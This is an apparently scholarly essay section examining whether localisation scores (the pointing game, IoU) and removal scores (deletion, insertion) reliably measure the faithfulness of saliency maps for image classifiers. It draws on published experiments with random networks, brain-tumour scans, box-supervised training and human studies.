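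A sign-language classifier provides a possible real example. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), the Grad-CAM++ maps fit closely around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps cover the whole hand and a little of the background. Grad-CAM still did better on both deletion and insertion, averaged over 200 test images. The paper attributes this to the network combining evidence from the whole hand. Insertion tends to favour spread-out maps, but deletion tends to favour concentrated ones, so the shape of the maps alone probably doesn't explain the result.

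An extreme case is a map that finds objects even if the network has learned nothing. In *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, Cao and Wu (2021) took trained networks and networks with random weights, added up all the channels of the last convolutional layer, kept the locations above the average, and drew a box around them. The table gives the percentage of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5, and includes results for CAM, which also uses the class weights.

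| Map and network | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random weights | CUB birds, trained | CUB birds, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed channels, ResNet-50 | 51.9 | 48.2 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Summed channels, ViT-Base | 50.9 | 40.5 | 48.6 | 31.9 |
| CAM, ResNet-50 | 52.9 | 33.8 | 50.0 | 26.0 |

Training ResNet-50 on more than a million labelled photographs improved the summed map's score on ImageNet by less than four points. Cao and Wu suggest that backgrounds have less texture than objects, so the rectifying units are more likely to set them to zero as the signal passes through the layers. Their evidence is mixed. Replacing the rectifying units with sigmoid functions lowered the random network's score to 45.5%, but replacing them with softplus, a smooth function that never reaches zero, raised it to 51.0%, so exact zeros are unnecessary.

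The result may reflect the leniency of the test as much as the network. Dabkowski and Gal's fixed central box has an error of 46.3% on ImageNet, so its accuracy is 53.7%, higher than every entry in the table's ImageNet columns. But CAM's score falls sharply with random weights, so a localisation score can drop when what the network learned is lost, if the map depends on it.

Another way to test this is to train a network on meaningless labels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of handwritten digits and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still gave positive attribution to most of the digit, and integrated gradients still showed its outline, although many of the signs had changed. These maps may still be correct, because the background is black and the network had only the digit to memorise. But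 attribution that falls on the digit doesn't show whether the network has learned to recognise digits or has memorised arbitrary labels.

### What can be said for the scores

These failures matter less when several methods explain the same network on the same images. Suppose the network relies on the background in 10% of the images and on the object in the rest. A perfectly faithful method then scores 90% in the pointing game. A method that scores 60% must miss the object in at least a third of the images where the network used it, and one that scores 97% must mark the object in some images where the network used the background. A low score can therefore be evidence that a method is unfaithful, but a high score doesn't establish that it is faithful. Nobody knows how often an ordinary network relies on the background, so small gaps between good methods are weak evidence that one is more faithful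 than another.

Images with several classes also make it harder to score well just by outlining objects. If a photograph contains a dog and a bicycle that don't overlap, a map that ignores the requested class has the same peak for both, so it can hit only one. Cao and Wu's summed channels could therefore score at most 50% on such images. A good score shows that the map responds to the requested class, although a separate dog detector with no access to the classifier would also score well.

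High scores may also be a sign that classifiers rely largely on the objects, which is how *Ablation Path Saliency* interprets them in its defence of the pointing game. A high score for RISE is better evidence of this than one for a map built from a network's internal activations, which may follow objects even in an untrained network. RISE uses only the classifier's output for randomly masked images, so its map peaks on the object only if revealing that area tends to raise the class probability. With ResNet-50, the peak landed on the object 86.4% of the time on VOC07.

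Sagemüller and Verdier's method scored 84.3% on 1,000 VOC07 images, compared with 90.5% for Grad-CAM. They suggest that their method might score lower because it is more sensitive to unstable behaviour in the classifier. This could be true, but anyone whose method scores badly could offer the same defence.

The pointing game, a localisation score, did help them detect artefacts that scored well on the method's own removal objective. With too little smoothing, many of their masks had excellent scores on that objective because they exploited the network's weaknesses. These masks disappeared once the smoothing filter reached a width of 5 pixels, and the pointing score peaked at 7.

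Another variant shows the danger of tuning for location. Smoothing had pushed its peaks towards the edge of the image, so Sagemüller and Verdier suppressed the map near the borders. On 100 VOC07 images, this raised the pointing score from 52.4% to 76.4%, while always pointing at the centre scored 71.4%. The improvement came from an assumption unrelated to the classifier, that objects are seldom at the edge.

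### A penalty that moved the maps into the tumour

Akter and colleagues tested whether a training method that improves localisation also improves faithfulness, as it should if better localisation means greater faithfulness. They used 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, each scan showing one of three types of tumour, which radiologists had outlined. They trained one ResNet-50 only to name the tumour and another with an added penalty called contrastive Grad-CAM consistency. This penalty trains the model so that its map moves with the image, flipping when the scan is flipped, and it doesn't use the outlines.

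Let $g_i$ be the Grad-CAM map of scan $i$, $T_i$ a random crop and flip, and $g_i'$ the map of the scan after that change. For each scan in a batch, the penalty is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(T_i(g_i),\, g_i')/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\text{sim}(T_i(g_i),\, g_j')/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity and $\tau = 0.5$. The penalty is small if the changed map of a scan resembles the map of the changed scan more than it resembles the maps of other scans. Akter and colleagues added it to the classification loss with a weight of 0.25.

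They repeated the comparison over five splits of the data, with no patient appearing in both the training and test sets. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the five splits. For region removal, they divided each scan into 70 patches and removed those with the highest average attribution first.

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy (%) | 93.63 ± 1.91 | 94.87 ± 1.56 |
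| Pointing game (%) | 27.24 ± 3.76 | 36.02 ± 4.00 |
| Attribution inside the tumour (%) | 11.17 ± 1.60 | 18.01 ± 2.70 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

Both localisation scores rose clearly for all three types of tumour. The removal scores were mixed: insertion and deletion both rose by 0.05, which is an improvement for insertion but a worse result for deletion, and region removal stayed the same. The difference between insertion and deletion remained 0.37, as one would expect if the second network simply gave somewhat higher probabilities to altered scans, whatever the quality of its maps. The changes in the removal scores are also no larger than the variation between the five divisions. The penalty most likely had no measurable effect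 on faithfulness.

The removal scores also conflict within individual tumour types. For meningiomas, deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41 while insertion fell from 0.96 to 0.90. For gliomas, insertion rose from 0.81 to 0.92 but region removal fell from 0.42 to 0.39. Both networks identified more than 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, although less than 6% of the attribution was inside the tumour. The networks may have used the surrounding anatomy, or Grad-CAM's 12 by 12 grid may have been too coarse for such small targets.

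Akter and colleagues tested one dataset, one architecture, one attribution method and one random seed. They didn't measure how consistently the maps moved with the image, which the penalty was designed to improve. Because the penalty changes the network, they compared maps from two networks rather than two maps of the same network. The experiment still shows that localisation can improve substantially without a matching gain in removal scores.

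### Classifiers trained on the boxes

Rao and colleagues made the localisation score itself a training objective. They started with networks trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on PASCAL VOC and COCO to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} - \lambda \cdot \text{mass-in-box}$$

so the network had to name the objects and also produce maps whose positive attribution lay inside the boxes. They compared this objective with three others, including one that pushes the map towards uniformly high values throughout the box. The mass objective gave the best mass-in-box scores, and the uniform one gave the best IoU. Boxes for only 25 VOC images, or 1% of the training set, were enough to raise the mass-in-box score by up to 23 points, with a loss of 0.3 points in F1, a measure of classification performance.

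After such training, a high score provides little information about the attribution method, because the network has been adjusted until that method's maps fall inside the boxes. It mainly measures how well the adjustment carries over to new images. The network may have come to rely on the objects, or it may still use the background and produce maps that hide this. The second is realistic, since Sarpong and Commey note that deliberate manipulation can produce arbitrary attribution maps with almost no change in the prediction.

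One has to look at the predictions to tell whether training changed what the network relies on or only the maps. On Waterbirds-100, training with boxes for 1% of the images raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%. A change in the maps alone couldn't have done this, so the network must have come to rely more on the birds. It still got nearly half of these images wrong, so the background probably still influenced its predictions.

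Rao and colleagues also trained the network to name the background instead of the bird, using the area outside the bird's box as the target. Accuracy on the hardest group rose from 56.6% to 62.8%. For this network, a faithful map should score badly against the bird's box.

On ordinary photographs, networks trained to concentrate their attribution inside the boxes usually lost some accuracy, although a few improved on both measures. Rao and colleagues attribute the loss partly to the networks using less context, which is as useful in the test photographs as in the training ones. If they are right, the original networks were benefiting from pixels outside the boxes, and a method that explained those networks faithfully would have scored lower for highlighting those pixels.

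### Whether people do better with well-placed maps

Localisation scores would also have a practical justification if maps that lie on the object helped people work with a classifier. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 lay participants. Each participant saw a series of images with the label and confidence given by a ResNet-34, and decided whether each label was correct. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or extremal perturbations. Others saw the three most similar training images of the predicted class, or a map from a salient-object detector, a separate network that marks the most prominent object independently of the classifier's decision. The table gives the participants' average accuracy on ImageNet and on a set of dog breeds, including images altered to fool the classifier.

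| What participants saw besides the label | ImageNet (%) | Dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Confidence and extremal perturbations | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Confidence and salient-object map | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Confidence and three similar images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of map are not statistically significant. Participants got about as much help from a map that explains nothing about the classifier as from Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, they did significantly worse with extremal perturbations than with the classifier's confidence alone, perhaps because a map of the dog's body doesn't show a non-expert which feature distinguishes the breed.

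Nguyen and colleagues then took 150 correctly classified images from each dataset and checked whether participants did better on images with higher localisation scores. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation with participants' accuracy was 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for box localisation. In every other case it was between −0.12 and 0.07. They mentioned deletion as another common substitute for testing maps on people but did not correlate it with accuracy.

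These correlations may understate the true relationship, because some images had as few as two participants per explanation, which makes the accuracy for a single image very noisy. The classifier was also right on every image used for the correlation, so the test only shows whether better-placed maps help people accept a correct label, not whether they help people notice a mistake, which is arguably the more important use. Even so, the results don't support using a localisation score in place of a study with people.

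Usefulness is also different from faithfulness. If a network identifies a bird from the surrounding water, a map that correctly highlights the water may confuse someone who is looking for the bird. A map that highlights the salient object may reassure them, even though it doesn't show what the network relied on.

### Whether removal scores are a better standard

Researchers who reject localisation scores usually turn to deletion, insertion and related tests, which don't assume that the network uses the object. They do have to assume something about what it means for a pixel to be absent. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two common definitions. If $S$ is the set of visible pixels, the output without the others can be

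$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big] \quad \text{or} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The first definition fills the gaps with reference values $x'$, such as black, regardless of the surrounding pixels. The second averages over complete images that are consistent with the visible pixels. The two agree in general only if the pixels are independent of one another, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph never are. Standard deletion uses the first definition with a single fill value because it is much easier to compute.

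Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, measured how much the choice of fill value matters. They scored nine attribution methods on 2,000 ImageNet images, using six removal-based tests and four kinds of fill: black, white and two kinds of random value. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$. When there are no ties, $\tau$ is the share of method pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

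When individual pixels were deleted, $\tau$ between the rankings from two fill values was sometimes below 0.2. At 0.2, the rankings agree on 60% of pairs, compared with about half for unrelated rankings. A researcher could therefore reverse many comparisons between methods by replacing pixels with white instead of black. Rankings were much more stable when patches of 14 by 14 pixels were removed, with $\tau$ always above 0.85. Akter and colleagues' deletion and insertion figures each come from one removal procedure, which is another reason to give little weight to differences of 0.05.

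Stassin and colleagues also included three dummy maps that use no information from the network: random values, an edge filter and a blob at the centre of the image. A reliable test of faithfulness should rank all three last, but none of the six tests did so consistently across networks and datasets. One test, which checks how steadily the class probability rises as pixels are restored, ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on another.

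The blob is a somewhat unfair dummy, because the object is often in the middle of the image and a classifier that uses the object will respond when the middle is removed. The random map has no such advantage, yet both pixel-by-pixel deletion and patch removal ranked it well with ResNet-50. Scattered black pixels probably damage the texture of the whole image, so the class probability falls quickly even if none of those pixels was especially important. Stassin and colleagues similarly find that speckled gradient maps tend to beat smoother ones, and they advise comparing only methods whose maps look alike.

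Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest the opposite for their brain scans: their fused map scored poorly on deletion because deleting scattered pixels does less damage than deleting a solid block. Both accounts could be right for different images and networks, but then the same deletion score can't be interpreted the same way in each case.

Stassin and colleagues recommend using several fill values, which would at least show when a ranking depends on one of them. But a test that gives similar rankings across fill values can still be a bad one. Patch removal was the most consistent of the six tests, and it still ranked random values above some real attribution methods.
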